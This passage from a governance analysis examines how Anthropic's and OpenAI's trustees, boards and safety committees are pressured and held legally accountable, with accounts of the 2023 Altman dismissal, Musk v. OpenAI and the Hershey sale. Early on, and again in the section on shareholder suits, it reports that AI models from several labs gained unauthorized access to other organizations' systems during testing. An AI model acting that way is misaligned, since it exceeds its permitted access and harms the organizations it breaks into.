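The PBC must also publish an annual report on its progress toward the mission, and the first was due about a year after the restructuring. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to use the report to give figures for the committee's funding and staff, and to explain how the committee learned of the incidents and what it did in response. Those figures would settle much of the argument over whether the committee can do its job. But the PBC writes the report, so the public would still depend on the company for information about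 the people overseeing it.

Anthropic's trustees face the same difficulty. Anthropic's and Meta's models also gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems, though Not For Private Gain considers OpenAI's incident arguably the most serious. The LTBT can request information from Anthropic, but a trustee who has not heard about an incident in testing cannot ask for the records. Requiring the company to report such incidents to the trust promptly would help trustees more than a broad right to ask questions.

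### Shared board seats and business ties

On safety and security, the PBC's mission-only rule aligns the duties that directors who sit on both of OpenAI's boards owe to the two organizations. This weakens the standard objection to the overlap, which is that the organizations' interests may differ.

The overlap removes an independent second opinion. Suppose the PBC's directors approve a release on Monday, and on Tuesday the committee asks the Foundation's board to support a delay. Most of the people at the second meeting would have attended the first. To back the committee, they would have to conclude that they had been wrong the day before, on much the same information. People do change their minds, but a review works better when the reviewers didn't make the original decision.

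Directors who sit on the boards of both the Foundation and the PBC have duties that conflict when money is at issue, for example if the PBC wants to issue shares on terms that would reduce the Foundation's stake. The restructuring agreements require these directors to attend annual training on their duties to each, which will help them recognize a conflict but not resolve it. Not For Private Gain suggested that OpenAI disclose specific conflicts and say whether the nonprofit's board has its own lawyers. Separate lawyers would be useful because they would represent only the nonprofit.

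The Foundation's wealth also puts pressure on its directors. Not For Private Gain valued the Foundation's stake in the company at close to $200 billion in September 2026. If halting a release reduced the company's value by 5%, the Foundation would lose about $10 billion that it could otherwise have given away. Directors would not receive any of that money, but a conscientious one could easily persuade herself that the delay was causing deaths that the Foundation's health programs could have prevented. The wish to save those lives is a more respectable motive than a bonus, and it would probably be harder for her to resist.

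David Vélez and Robin Vince also have business ties to OpenAI. Both run companies that are important enough customers for OpenAI to profile on its website, and Not For Private Gain warned that this may create conflicts of interest. It is unclear how these ties would influence the two directors, because a bank wants new models early and on good terms but also has strong reasons to want reliable ones. The greater concern is that the PBC's board decides for itself whether such a relationship compromises a director's independence. As of September, Not For Private Gain was still asking OpenAI to say which directors it considers independent and what standard it uses.

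Gioino (2026) reports in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* that the law professor Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School studied companies in which "mission guardians" can override investors. Fried argues that OpenAI's trustees are hardly more constrained than the directors of 2023 and that their successors could do investors great harm. He does not expect the current trustees to do "anything crazy," and the overlap is a good reason to agree with him because it makes a sudden revolt unlikely. That should reassure investors but worry anyone who wants the trustees to be able to revolt.

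Anthropic avoids most of these problems by keeping its trustees off the company's board, but business ties can still affect the directors they elect. Jay Kreps, a software executive, gave up his trust-elected seat in May 2026, presumably because of a conflict of interest, according to loops. If so, he was right to resign, but his departure left the trust without its board majority for months. A trust that chooses executives as directors will need to replace them quickly when their companies' interests conflict with Anthropic's.

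### The threat to leave: OpenAI in November 2023

Four directors of the OpenAI nonprofit dismissed Altman on November 17, 2023: the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the outside directors Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. They had the legal power to dismiss him, but when they publicly complained about his candor, they did not identify what he had concealed or explain whether it related to safety.

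Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, quickly offered jobs to Altman and to staff who wanted to follow him. Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to accept, Gioino writes, and Sutskever himself signed their letter. When Altman returned, Sutskever, Toner and McCauley lost their board seats, while D'Angelo kept his.

Conditions in this episode unusually favored the employees' threat to leave. Microsoft's offer meant that they could leave and keep working together, so they risked much less than people who quit a job usually do. Many also had a financial stake in OpenAI that would have lost most of its value if the company collapsed. If the board had held firm, it would have kept control of the nonprofit but lost the people whose work it was supposed to oversee. Since they could do the same research elsewhere, the board could not even claim that holding firm would make AI development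 safer.

The board made matters worse by failing to explain itself. News reports said that safety concerns were part of the reason for the dismissal, but the directors did not give the staff a case they could assess, so even employees who cared a great deal about safety could not tell whether to support them. Former directors testified at the Musk trial in 2026 that Altman had misled them, about two and a half years after that account could have affected the outcome. Legal caution may explain their silence, and a fuller explanation might not have worked, but trustees who want employees to accept a painful decision have to tell them why they made it.

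Fried concludes that the directors achieved the opposite of what they wanted. Altman stayed, the board members most concerned with safety left, and prominent safety researchers later departed. This is a fair description of the events, but it doesn't show that the dismissal caused all of them. Some of the researchers might have left anyway, over later disputes or for better opportunities. The failure also doesn't prove that the directors should have done nothing, if their complaints about Altman were true.

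The employees' revolt can be read more sympathetically as a form of accountability, and this reading has some merit. The employees questioned a powerful board that had not explained its decision, and they imposed consequences. But nobody had asked them to represent the public, and they had money at stake, so their judgment cannot replace that of the people the mission is supposed to benefit.

The directors formally chose their own colleagues. Gioino reports Fried's view that Altman selected the current board himself, which overstates his role in that formal process. But Altman and his supporters had shown that they could reject a board they disliked, and every later director joined knowing this. The episode replaced three directors and gave their successors a reason to be cautious about using the power to dismiss him.

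Sutskever and Mira Murati, who briefly served as interim chief executive during the crisis, have since founded AI companies. Fried and Reiter note that neither company gives guardians power over investors. This is weak evidence about whether such trustees can work, because founders have many reasons to prefer a simpler structure. It does suggest that two insiders who saw the arrangement fail were not eager to copy it.

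### Investors who go around the trustees

Fried and Reiter's other example is Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the ice cream company in 2000, it agreed to a self-perpetuating board of independent directors who could override Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 that board announced, over Unilever's objections, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the license of the company that sold its ice cream in Israel. Boycotts and lawsuits followed. Seven American states sold pension fund holdings worth almost $1 billion, and Unilever's market value fell by between $20 billion and $26 billion in the following months, although a multinational of that size can lose value for many other reasons.

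Ben & Jerry's independent directors had secure seats and could make decisions for the brand, but Unilever controlled enough of the business to make those decisions irrelevant. In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream, which the directors had tried to prevent. It later spun off its ice cream business altogether.

Trustees of AI companies are in a stronger position, because they choose directors of the parent company itself. An investor cannot simply sign a contract that bypasses OpenAI's Foundation. But investors can offer a low price for the company's shares, which lets management blame the governance structure and ask for changes. Fried said he would not be surprised if OpenAI went back to the attorneys general to ask for such changes before a public offering. Not For Private Gain, which cites reports of an offering in 2027 or sooner, calls on OpenAI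 to confirm that the Foundation's appointment powers and the committee's authority will survive it.

Anthropic's investors had more direct means of influence before its listing. According to Gioino's account of Fried and Reiter's paper, the supermajority failsafe let them end the trust and remove the directors it had appointed. Fried approved of this "kill switch" because trustees who fear dismissal will back off before they do investors serious harm. His argument is reasonable if the main danger is reckless trustees, but if it is reckless AI development, the argument closely describes capture, since the trustees would be backing off to please the people whose influence they exist to limit. The 2024 post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* criticized Anthropic for not showing that the trust could do anything its stockholders disliked.

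Investors also had a say in board decisions. According to loops, earlier versions of Anthropic's charter required approval from either 61% of the directors or the director chosen by preferred shareholders for certain matters listed in a secret agreement. Four trust-elected directors on a board of seven make up only 57%, so even with all of its seats filled, the trust's majority would have needed another vote on those matters. Anthropic dropped that rule from its charter in September 2026, although loops thought a private agreement with investors probably still gave the preferred shareholders' director some powers.

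### The founders' and employees' leverage at Anthropic

Since the listing, the greater pressure on Anthropic's trustees has come from the founders. According to thezvi, the founders can overrule the trust with the employees' help, but this is hard to confirm and is best treated as one careful reader's interpretation. Anthropic's summary at the front of the filing does not mention an override or list the matters on which employees may vote, which Popular AI describes as "specified protections."

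If he is right, the trustees' independence depends heavily on Anthropic's staff. The founders have an advantage with these voters because they run the company that employs them, and because many employees would lose money if a decision by the trust lowered the share price. But the founders could not act alone, so trustees who persuaded enough employees could keep their position. Anthropic's staff may be able to influence who governs the company by voting, whereas OpenAI's staff had to threaten to resign in 2023. Voting would let employees oppose either side without destroying the business.

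That possibility gives trustees a reason to explain their decisions to staff regularly, including the unpopular ones, before any dispute. A trust that employees know only from press releases will have trouble winning their votes in a crisis. But trustees who do this would be under constant pressure to stay popular with the workforce, which is another way for them to lose their independence.

The trustees' position should become stronger as founders leave. According to CNA's *Anthropic seeks Palantir-style voting control for seven co-founders ahead of IPO*, which relayed The Information's pre-filing reporting, the founders' 50.1% depended on three of the seven keeping a minimum number of shares. thezvi expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough of them have gone. The founders would therefore risk more in a walkout than Altman did. If enough of them quit, the trust would gain formal power,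 but the company would have lost most of the people who built it.

The trust's Class T stock may not be permanent. KSL reports that Anthropic has planned for the stock's disappearance and says in its filing that this is to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change." If someone outside the mission acquired the stock, the directors would still have to follow the company's public benefit provisions. But those provisions protect the mission better than they protect the trustees, who could lose their power even if Anthropic's stated mission stayed the same.

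The law gives Anthropic's directors some protection from investors. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told Boston 25 News in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* that Twitter's directors could hardly refuse Elon Musk's offer, even if they distrusted him, because the price was so high. The directors of a public benefit corporation can consider more than price. So a rich buyer cannot use the directors' duty to shareholders to force a sale of Anthropic, and the directors don't need the trust to protect them from that pressure.

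It helps much less against the company's need for money. thezvi puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, against $131 billion on hand before the offering. Adding the roughly $120 billion that the offering raised would still have covered less than a third of those commitments. Anthropic needs revenue from new models to pay the rest, and some of the technology companies that hold its non-voting shares also supply the computing power. A trustee who favored a long pause would have to explain how Anthropic could afford it, which could affect her decision even if nobody threatened her.

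## Who can hold trustees to account in law

A trustee who gives in to management or investors has failed the mission, but she faces legal consequences only if somebody has standing, the right to bring the matter before a court. Very few people or bodies have standing against the trustees of Anthropic or OpenAI.

| Whose conduct | Who can sue | Over what | What a court might order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
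| The LTBT's trustees | Anthropic, and groups of shareholders with enough stock held for long enough | Failing to pursue the trust's purpose | Performance of their duties, a ban on a planned step, possibly removal |
| Anthropic's directors | Shareholders above a minimum holding | Failing to balance profit, the people affected and the public benefit | A ban on a planned step, or a fresh decision; damages are less likely |
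| The OpenAI Foundation's directors | The attorneys general of Delaware and California | Breaching their duties to the mission, or OpenAI's promises to the two states | Compliance, a block on a transaction, possibly removal |
| OpenAI Group's directors | Shareholders above a minimum holding, including the Foundation | The same balance, or neglect of the mission on safety and security | As for Anthropic's directors |

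The last column lists remedies ordinarily available to courts in trust, charity and company cases. How readily a judge would use them against an AI company's trustees is largely guesswork.

### Suing the Long-Term Benefit Trust

English and American courts traditionally refused to uphold most private trusts that had no beneficiaries, because nobody could take the trustees to court for ignoring their instructions. Delaware lets such trusts name enforcers. Morley and colleagues mentioned no public official or outside charity among the enforcers of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT).

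Anthropic seems more likely to sue its trustees for being too hard on the company than for being too soft. A company's board normally decides whether the company sues, and the trust elects at least three of Anthropic's seven directors. If the trustees had chosen weak directors, those directors would have to vote to sue the people who chose them. They would find it easier to support a suit against trustees who had become too demanding. The founders can choose three other directors. They probably also have influence over the seventh, according to HeadTopics, and an Associated Press story carried by Boston 25 News supports that account.

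A group of shareholders can sue only if it holds enough stock for long enough, but Morley and colleagues did not say how much stock or how long. At Anthropic's size, even a low percentage would exclude nearly everyone. The offering valued the company at $1.5 trillion, so a 1% requirement, for example, would mean holding about $15 billion of stock. The founders and the large technology companies that invested in Anthropic are the most likely to qualify. Morley and colleagues described the requirement as a share of equity, not of votes, so investors with non-voting stock may qualify too.

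A minimum holding period excludes both a corporate raider who buys shares to attack the trust and a foundation or pension fund that buys shares to defend the mission.

The trustees must use their powers to ensure that Anthropic combines its pursuit of profit with its mission and the interests of the people it affects. These shareholders could therefore argue that the trustees had neglected either profit or safety. But an investor who sued over safety would be paying for a lawsuit that might lower the value of her shares if she won.

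One possible exception is a "public benefit" fund to which Anthropic has pledged at least 5% of its stock, according to Boston 25 News. If people independent of the company ran the fund and it met the thresholds, it could become an enforcer with both a large holding and a reason to care about the mission. This would improve the design with little change, because the right to sue already exists and all that is missing is a shareholder who would use it for the public.

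A case against the LTBT's trustees would probably be heard in Delaware, because the trust has, alongside its voting trustees, an Administrative Trustee there, a trust institution whose narrow job is to secure the state's jurisdiction and law. Judges in trust cases can order trustees to do their duty, forbid a breach, reverse some improper acts and remove trustees for serious misconduct. Awarding money would make less sense, because the trust's main asset is a share with no economic rights.

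When a trust agreement leaves a choice to the trustees, courts generally ask whether they acted honestly and considered the right things, not whether they chose well. A judge would therefore be reluctant to choose between two qualified candidates for Anthropic's board. A court would act against a trustee who sold her vote and might act against one who never read her papers, but it would be unlikely to act against one who was merely timid.

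The unpublished agreement may change much of this. Trust law ordinarily lets one trustee sue another for a breach, which would be valuable on a board this small, but the agreement may limit that right. It may also excuse honest mistakes or require the company to pay the trustees' legal costs. Some of these terms would be sensible, since few good candidates would serve for modest pay if one lawsuit could ruin them. But nobody can judge how exposed the trustees are to lawsuits without reading the agreement.

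### Suits by shareholders under section 367

The directors of a public benefit corporation can face a different kind of lawsuit. Section 365 of Delaware's corporation law imposes their balancing duty, and section 367 lets only shareholders whose holdings meet a minimum size sue to enforce it.

For a company listed on a stock exchange, the minimum usually quoted is the lesser of 2% of the outstanding shares or stock worth $2 million, which plaintiffs can pool their holdings to reach. Delaware amends its corporation law often, so anyone planning a suit should check the current text. The two tests are wildly different at Anthropic. According to WFTV's *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation*, the company sold its shares at $83 each:

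- 2% of $1.5 trillion is $30 billion.
- $2,000,000 ÷ $83 is about 24,100 shares.

The lower figure applies, so a wealthy individual or a small pension fund could qualify alone. Someone with 100 shares would need to join about 240 others with the same holding. If the share price rises, fewer shares are needed.

OpenAI Group's shares are not listed, so only the 2% test would apply to it. The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'* gives a valuation of $852 billion, 2% of which is about $17 billion. Microsoft and the Foundation hold far more than that, but an ordinary employee does not. If OpenAI lists its shares, many more people will be able to sue its directors over how they balance competing interests.

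OpenAI's investors can also act without going to court. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) explains that a two-thirds shareholder vote can remove directors of the PBC, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If the Foundation still held 26% of the votes and opposed a removal, investors who wanted it would need about 90% of the remaining votes. They could remove a very unpopular director, but they could not quickly replace the whole board.

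Winning a suit under section 367 is much harder than qualifying to bring one. Under Delaware law, directors meet the balancing duty if their decision was informed, free of personal conflicts and one that a sensible person might have made. Suppose Anthropic's directors read a report that a new model could help criminals attack hospitals, discuss it for an afternoon and approve the release with some extra safeguards. A shareholder who sues because she thinks the safeguards are too weak will probably lose. She has a better chance if the directors never asked for the report, or if some of them stood to gain personally from the launch.

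The duty's vagueness also helps the directors. Experts told Boston 25 News that Anthropic has wide leeway in how it measures whether it is benefiting society. Sarah Kreps of Cornell worries that people inside Silicon Valley may not ask the right questions about what public benefit means. Without an agreed measure, a judge will find it hard to call the board's answer unreasonable. Existing listed PBCs, such as the eyewear company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are much smaller and don't raise questions on this scale.

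These suits do not directly reach the trustees, because section 365 applies to the company's directors. Shareholders might instead argue that a trust that elects most of a board is a controlling stockholder, and so owes duties of loyalty under Delaware law. Nasdaq's "controlled company" label wouldn't settle whether the trust is a controlling stockholder, since the label serves a different purpose. A court might also hesitate to apply rules written for self-interested owners to people with no financial stake.

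People who own no stock cannot use section 367, however badly the company has harmed them. If an Anthropic model has broken into a business's computers, the business may be able to sue Anthropic under ordinary law for the cost of repairs. But it cannot ask a judge to decide that Anthropic's board gave too little weight to the people the company's testing put at risk, or that the trustees should have replaced the directors responsible. Under Delaware's statute, directors owe no duty to a person merely because she has an interest in the public benefit.

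The business could buy $2 million of stock, but that may not help with past harm. A shareholder who sues on the company's behalf must usually have owned stock when the conduct took place, so the business would have needed to buy its shares before the break-in.

A narrow right to sue is defensible. If anyone could challenge how Anthropic balances its duties, competitors and cranks would, and judges would end up running the company. But that doesn't explain why only investors should have the right, when they are the group the PBC form was meant to stop favoring.

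Listing benefits the public indirectly. Investors can sue a listed company that misleads them, so Anthropic must be more careful about what it claims for its safety work and its trust. Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis told Boston 25 News that this pressure to be transparent could be as powerful as the other mechanisms in Anthropic's structure. Shareholder suits would also become more important if the trust lost its Class T stock, since there might be no trustees left to hold the directors to their public benefit duty.

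### Why charities answer to attorneys general

A charity has no shareholders, and its beneficiaries are often too numerous or too vaguely defined to defend themselves. Donors usually give up control of their money when they give it. Without further legal provision, nobody would have the right to object if a charity's directors ignored its purpose. American states therefore give that right to a public official, usually the attorney general, who is the state's chief lawyer.

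Delaware's attorney general can hold OpenAI's nonprofit to account in law. The Delaware Department of Justice identifies the nonprofit's beneficiaries as "all of humanity." California's attorney general can also hold it to account, because that office supervises charities from other states that do business or hold assets in California.

This gives the two officials power over OpenAI's trustees that no public official is known to have over Anthropic's. Not For Private Gain argues that they could in principle intervene if the Foundation's directors appointed, or failed to remove, company directors who undermined the mission. They could also act if the Safety and Security Committee allowed the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons. A court would still have to find a breach of duty, not just a bad decision, but the plaintiff would not need to own shares.

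The attorneys general have less power over OpenAI's business than they once did. They supervise charities, and OpenAI's nonprofit, the Foundation, used to control the company's management. Since October 2025, its control has mostly been limited to the choice of directors and decisions about safety and security. A product aimed at lonely teenagers or a lobbying campaign against regulation may be bad for humanity, but unless it counts as a safety matter, the Foundation has no direct power over it for an attorney general to supervise.

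The review of OpenAI's restructuring shows what an attorney general can achieve without winning a case. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, spent more than a year on it and hired independent lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to examine the finances. After she and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, pressed OpenAI, the company abandoned its plan to end the nonprofit's control. They had unusually strong leverage then because OpenAI wanted assurance, before completing the deal, that neither would object. It no longer needs that assurance, so they now rely mostly on the promises it made in return.

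### What OpenAI promised the two states

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) is the more detailed public record of those promises. Not For Private Gain counts 20 concessions across the agreements with the two states. Besides the annual report and the two Foundation-only directors, the main ones in California's memorandum concern:

- **Control.** The Foundation keeps its power over the PBC's board for as long as it holds a special class of stock, called Class N (unrelated to Anthropic's non-voting Class N). The PBC needs the Foundation's written approval to sell the business, change its mission or create most kinds of new voting stock.
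- **Safety.** The committee that can halt a release stays with the nonprofit. OpenAI must give the attorney general the contract that sets out the committee's approval right, and the Foundation must give notice before making material changes to its authority.
- **Resources.** The PBC must support the Foundation's work free of charge. If the two disagree about what the Foundation reasonably needs, the Foundation's board decides.
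- **Independence.** Independent directors must make up a majority of the PBC's board and fill every seat on its audit, compensation and nominating committees.

Under the term on resources, OpenAI's managers can't simply refuse a reasonable request from the Foundation's board, even though the Safety and Security Committee may lack dedicated staff. But the Foundation's board is less likely to make such a request because its membership overlaps with that of the company's board.

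Delaware secured broadly the same terms on control, safety, the mission and access to the PBC's staff and research, and made them a condition of its decision not to object. It also gets advance notice of significant governance changes.

California monitors OpenAI's promises through meetings and notices. Members of the Foundation's Mission & Strategy Committee must be available to meet the attorney general's office twice a year, and senior people from the PBC every quarter. OpenAI must help set the agenda and provide timely information about its operations. The public won't see any of this unless someone publishes it, but regular meetings are still better than waiting for a scandal, because an official who meets the same executives every quarter can notice when they have dropped a promise.

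The memorandum does not require OpenAI to report a safety incident when it happens. OpenAI could attend every scheduled meeting and still not tell the attorney general about a breach until months after its staff first noticed something wrong. A short clause requiring prompt notice of serious incidents would have been useful in the summer of 2026.

The Foundation must give California 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control of the PBC, a change to the PBC's mission, a material reduction in the rights of the Foundation's special stock, or a move of either headquarters out of California. The notice must include all the material facts, and an incomplete one doesn't count as filed. The attorney general can hire experts to examine a material transaction and charge the Foundation for the reasonable cost.

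A right to notice is much weaker than a veto. The memorandum mentions the attorney general's cost of "making the determination" about a transaction, but it does not expressly let him refuse one. If he objected, he would have to persuade the Foundation to stop or ask a court to intervene. Three weeks' notice would give him little time to find experts, understand a transaction worth hundreds of billions of dollars and prepare a case against some of the country's best-paid lawyers.

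The promise about OpenAI's Charter is even weaker. In the Charter, OpenAI committed to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence first, and to start assisting it. The PBC agreed to publish the Charter as the principles it will use to pursue its mission. Not For Private Gain considers this an important concession but notes that the commitment would legally bind the company only if it were in the PBC's certificate of incorporation. An attorney general could argue that ignoring the Charter breaks the agreement, but would have trouble persuading a judge to order OpenAI to help a rival.

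### What a breach would lead to

California's memorandum with OpenAI sets no fine and does not automatically take power away from a board that breaks its commitments. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement without the other's written consent. In practice, the attorney general would first complain, then threaten to sue, and finally ask a judge to make OpenAI comply.

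Some promises would be easy to enforce, because a judge can check whether the annual report exists and count the directors who sit on only one board. It would be much harder to prove that the committee's approval right is not "effective," or that the Foundation's directors put the PBC's revenue ahead of the mission.

The memorandum's terms seem binding, though OpenAI's lawyers might also argue that they are not. The words "It is therefore agreed" come just before the list of terms, and Not For Private Gain treats them as binding requirements. But the memorandum also calls them "representations" that the attorney general understands OpenAI will implement, which sounds more like a description of plans than a contract. A deputy general counsel of OpenAI OpCo, an operating company the nonprofit Foundation controls, signed on the Foundation's behalf.

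If OpenAI gave the attorney general false or incomplete information, he has a stronger threat, which is to try to reopen the restructuring itself. His decision not to object depended on the accuracy of that information, and he reserved all his rights. But investors have since committed money on the basis of the new structure, and a public offering would add thousands more who had no part in any deception. Judges dislike undoing transactions that so many people have relied on, so an attorney general would more likely use the threat to negotiate stricter terms.

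Breaking the memorandum could also be evidence that the directors breached their general duties to the charity. Courts can remove charity directors for serious breaches, although they usually prefer an order that fixes the problem.

California's AI safety law, SB 53, offers a separate route that carries penalties. Not For Private Gain says OpenAI could face them for failing to comply with its Frontier Governance Framework, which it published in May 2026 partly to meet that law. The group calls this document a watered-down version of OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework. For example, the new one mostly covers models that OpenAI deploys externally, while the older one also covers models used internally. The clearest legal penalty therefore applies to the weaker set of promises, and it would fall on the company, not the trustees.

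Both attorneys general have said they are willing to act. Bonta promised to keep "a close eye" on OpenAI, and Jennings said her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom." But they can also choose not to act, which is the weak point in the system. A shareholder with a good claim can file it herself, while a member of the public who believes OpenAI has broken its promises can only write to an attorney general. Not For Private Gain has done this publicly and in detail, and in September 2026 it was still asking the attorneys general to pay attention to what OpenAI disclosed.

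### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk tried to enforce OpenAI's charitable mission without waiting for either official. He helped found the nonprofit in 2015 and gave it $38 million through an intermediary. In 2024 he sued OpenAI, Sam Altman and co-founder Greg Brockman, accusing them of "stealing a charity." Microsoft was also a defendant. Musk later sought $150 billion in damages, Altman's removal and the reversal of the 2025 restructuring.

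The case went to trial in federal court in Oakland, California. On May 18, 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, so Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers could have rejected it, but she accepted it at once and dismissed all of Musk's claims.

The time limits were three years for breach of a charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to The Free Press Journal. International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) gives the cut-off dates as August 2021 for the first claim, August 2022 for the second and November 2021 for the third. Musk argued that he did not understand the full extent of OpenAI's change until 2023. OpenAI answered that a co-founder who knew its inner workings should have realized much earlier, and the jurors agreed that Musk had waited too long.

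The verdict was that Musk sued too late, so the court did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable mission. Musk is right that the verdict left this open, but wrong to treat it as an accepted fact that Altman and Brockman stole a charity. The verdict also gives little guidance on whether a donor has standing to enforce the mission. Standing did not stop Musk's case before trial, but the finding that he sued too late does not establish that a donor who sues on time would have standing.

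Musk announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States. A separate appeal by his company xAI, under way in July 2026, concerned trade secrets. If the Ninth Circuit upholds the verdict on timing, it may not need to rule on standing or the mission either.

The timing rule makes it hard to protect a mission from gradual change. OpenAI, for example, added its for-profit arm in 2019 and changed in stages after that. A donor may look paranoid if they sue at the first sign of change, but may be too late if they wait for proof. An attorney general who meets the company every quarter is better placed to act in time.

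Musk was also a poor substitute for a neutral guardian. He owned a competing AI company, and OpenAI's lawyer called the suit an attempt to sabotage a rival. The risk of bad motives explains why the law limits who can sue on a charity's behalf, though such motives don't make a plaintiff's claim false. Still, the lawsuit made OpenAI's directors answer questions under oath, and without it the public might never have heard Zico Kolter's testimony about his committee's delays.

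### The Hershey sale

The main worry about attorneys general is that they answer to voters in one state, who may not want what a charity's beneficiaries want. The Hershey case is the classic example. Milton Hershey, the chocolate maker, gave control of his company to a trust that supports a boarding school for disadvantaged children in Hershey, Pennsylvania. In 2002 the trustees decided to sell the trust's controlling stake to spread its wealth across other investments.

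Residents and workers protested, fearing that a buyer would close factories. Mike Fisher, the state's attorney general, asked a court to stop the sale. He was also the Republican candidate for governor in that November's election, which he lost. In September a judge issued a temporary order blocking the sale, and the trustees soon gave up the plan.

In a 2008 article in the *Columbia Law Review*, the law professors Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff estimated what his intervention had cost. They used an event study, which compares a share's price after a piece of news with the price expected from movements in the wider market. Hershey's shares jumped on news of the possible sale and fell when the trustees abandoned it. Klick and Sitkoff concluded that blocking the sale had cost the trust hundreds of millions of dollars, and shareholders as a whole billions.

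The criticism is persuasive from the children's point of view. A trustee with most of a school's money in one company is taking a large, avoidable risk, and a high offer is a good opportunity to reduce it. The official who was supposed to protect the children's interests instead kept their money where it was, and his decision pleased voters.

Fisher's defenders reasonably reply that share prices measure what the sale was worth to shareholders and leave out the workers who might have lost their jobs. Milton Hershey built the town as well as the school, so destroying the town's main employer would arguably have gone against his wishes. The court order blocked the sale only until a judge could hear the full case, which matters when a sale can't be undone. Elections are also partly meant to make officials consider what voters want.

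The two sides disagree about whom the attorney general was supposed to represent. If he represented the children, he probably failed them. If he represented the public's wider interest in the charity, whether he served it depends on how many jobs a buyer would have cut, which an event study cannot measure.

OpenAI's case has the same tension on a larger scale. Its beneficiaries are all of humanity, almost none of whom vote in Delaware or California. In the first commitment of California's memorandum, OpenAI agrees to keep its nonprofit and PBC headquarters in the state, and its introduction includes praise for the company's thousands of jobs and more than a billion dollars a year in economic benefit. The commitment is subject to the Foundation's mission and the boards' legal duties. But if the mission ever required OpenAI to shrink, or to help a competitor in another country, California's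 attorney general would have to argue for a loss of jobs and tax revenue in the state.

Delaware has fewer OpenAI jobs to protect, so its attorney general could provide a useful second opinion. But Delaware earns much of its revenue from companies that choose to incorporate there, and its attorney general might worry that being very hard on OpenAI would drive others away. Klick and Sitkoff criticized an official for intervening to please voters. With OpenAI, local interests are at least as likely to lead an official to do nothing, which would be harder to detect because there would be no court order to study.

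## Whether trustees need a public mandate

The elected attorneys general of Delaware and California supervise OpenAI's trustees, but only about one in every 200 people in the world lives in those states. No elected attorney general supervises Anthropic's trustees.

Legitimacy is a trustee's right to do her work, and it differs from a good reputation. Even a trustee who does excellent work may struggle to say what gives her that right. Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane, in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, distinguish an institution's right to rule from people's belief that it has one. Investors' willingness to buy Anthropic's shares suggests that they accept the company's trust, but it can't show that the trust has a right to power over people who don't own shares.

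Dario Amodei has conceded that he has no mandate. When Anderson Cooper asked on *60 Minutes* in November 2025 who had elected him and Sam Altman, Amodei replied, "No one. Honestly, no one," according to Fortune (2025). He added that he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies and a few people making decisions about AI. He later told a podcast that the power of some AI companies came partly from chance, Fortune (2026) reported. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes an essay in which he listed AI companies themselves among the technology's risks. Reason's *Anthropic's CEO Says AI Needs More Regulation* (2025) criticizes him for favoring the kind of regulation Anthropic can afford. That criticism may be fair, but his motives don't change the fact that nobody elected him or the trustees who are supposed to check him.

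### The democratic objection

Critics of unelected trustees can put their case as a short argument:

1. The decisions of companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI may gravely affect people who did not consent to them.
2. People who hold that kind of power need authorization from those affected, or must answer to them.
3. The trustees have no such authorization and do not answer to those people.
4. So the trustees' power lacks legitimacy.

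Anthropic said it created the trust because its decisions may gravely affect outsiders, so it can hardly dispute that they may. Someone who regards AI as an ordinary technology can reject that claim, but then has little reason to want trustees at all.

The claim that such power must be authorized or answerable is harder to assess. Taken literally, it would cover drug companies and aircraft makers, which can also kill people who never agreed to the risk. Few people think Boeing's directors should be elected. But most people expect elected legislatures to write safety rules and regulators to ground unsafe planes, which gives the public authority over the company through the law, whoever sits on its board.

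On this view, trustees need a mandate only where the law leaves the gravest decisions to them. It now leaves many of those decisions to them. The Food and Drug Administration must approve a new drug before anyone can sell it in the United States. California's SB 53 requires no such approval for a new AI model, and it enforces a safety framework that the developer wrote. This strengthens the objection, but it also shifts much of the blame from the trustees to the legislatures.

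It is also unclear who could give the mandate. Congress represents about 4% of the world's population. Anthropic's purpose refers to humanity's long-term benefit, which presumably includes people who have not been born and cannot vote. A mandate from American voters would be better than none, but it would leave out most of the people the objection is about.

The claim that trustees have no authorization is mostly true, with two qualifications. Delaware's elected legislature passed the statutes that allow purpose trusts and public benefit corporations, so the LTBT rests on a public decision. But those statutes let almost anyone create a trust for almost any lawful purpose, and lawmakers never considered whether the LTBT's trustees should choose most of the directors of a company worth $1.5 trillion. OpenAI's trustees have a stronger claim to authorization, because two elected attorneys general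 examined the Foundation's new role and negotiated conditions for it, although they did not choose the Foundation's directors.

Consulting outsiders does not give a company a public mandate. Before Anthropic published its constitution for Claude, which sets out how its models should behave, more than a dozen outsiders reviewed it, including a California judge and a Vatican official. Another reviewer, the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain, noted that Anthropic openly accepts that the document does not flow "from the governed," according to Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026). The reviewers could improve the document, but the company was free to ignore them, and the public had no say in choosing them.

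### Trustees as a limit on private power

Defenders of the trustees can fairly reply that the trustees did not create the power that worries the critics. If the LTBT disappeared, Anthropic would still build powerful models, and its founders and investors, who are also unelected and have money at stake, would presumably choose every director. Abolishing the trust in the name of democracy would therefore leave the public with one fewer check on the company.

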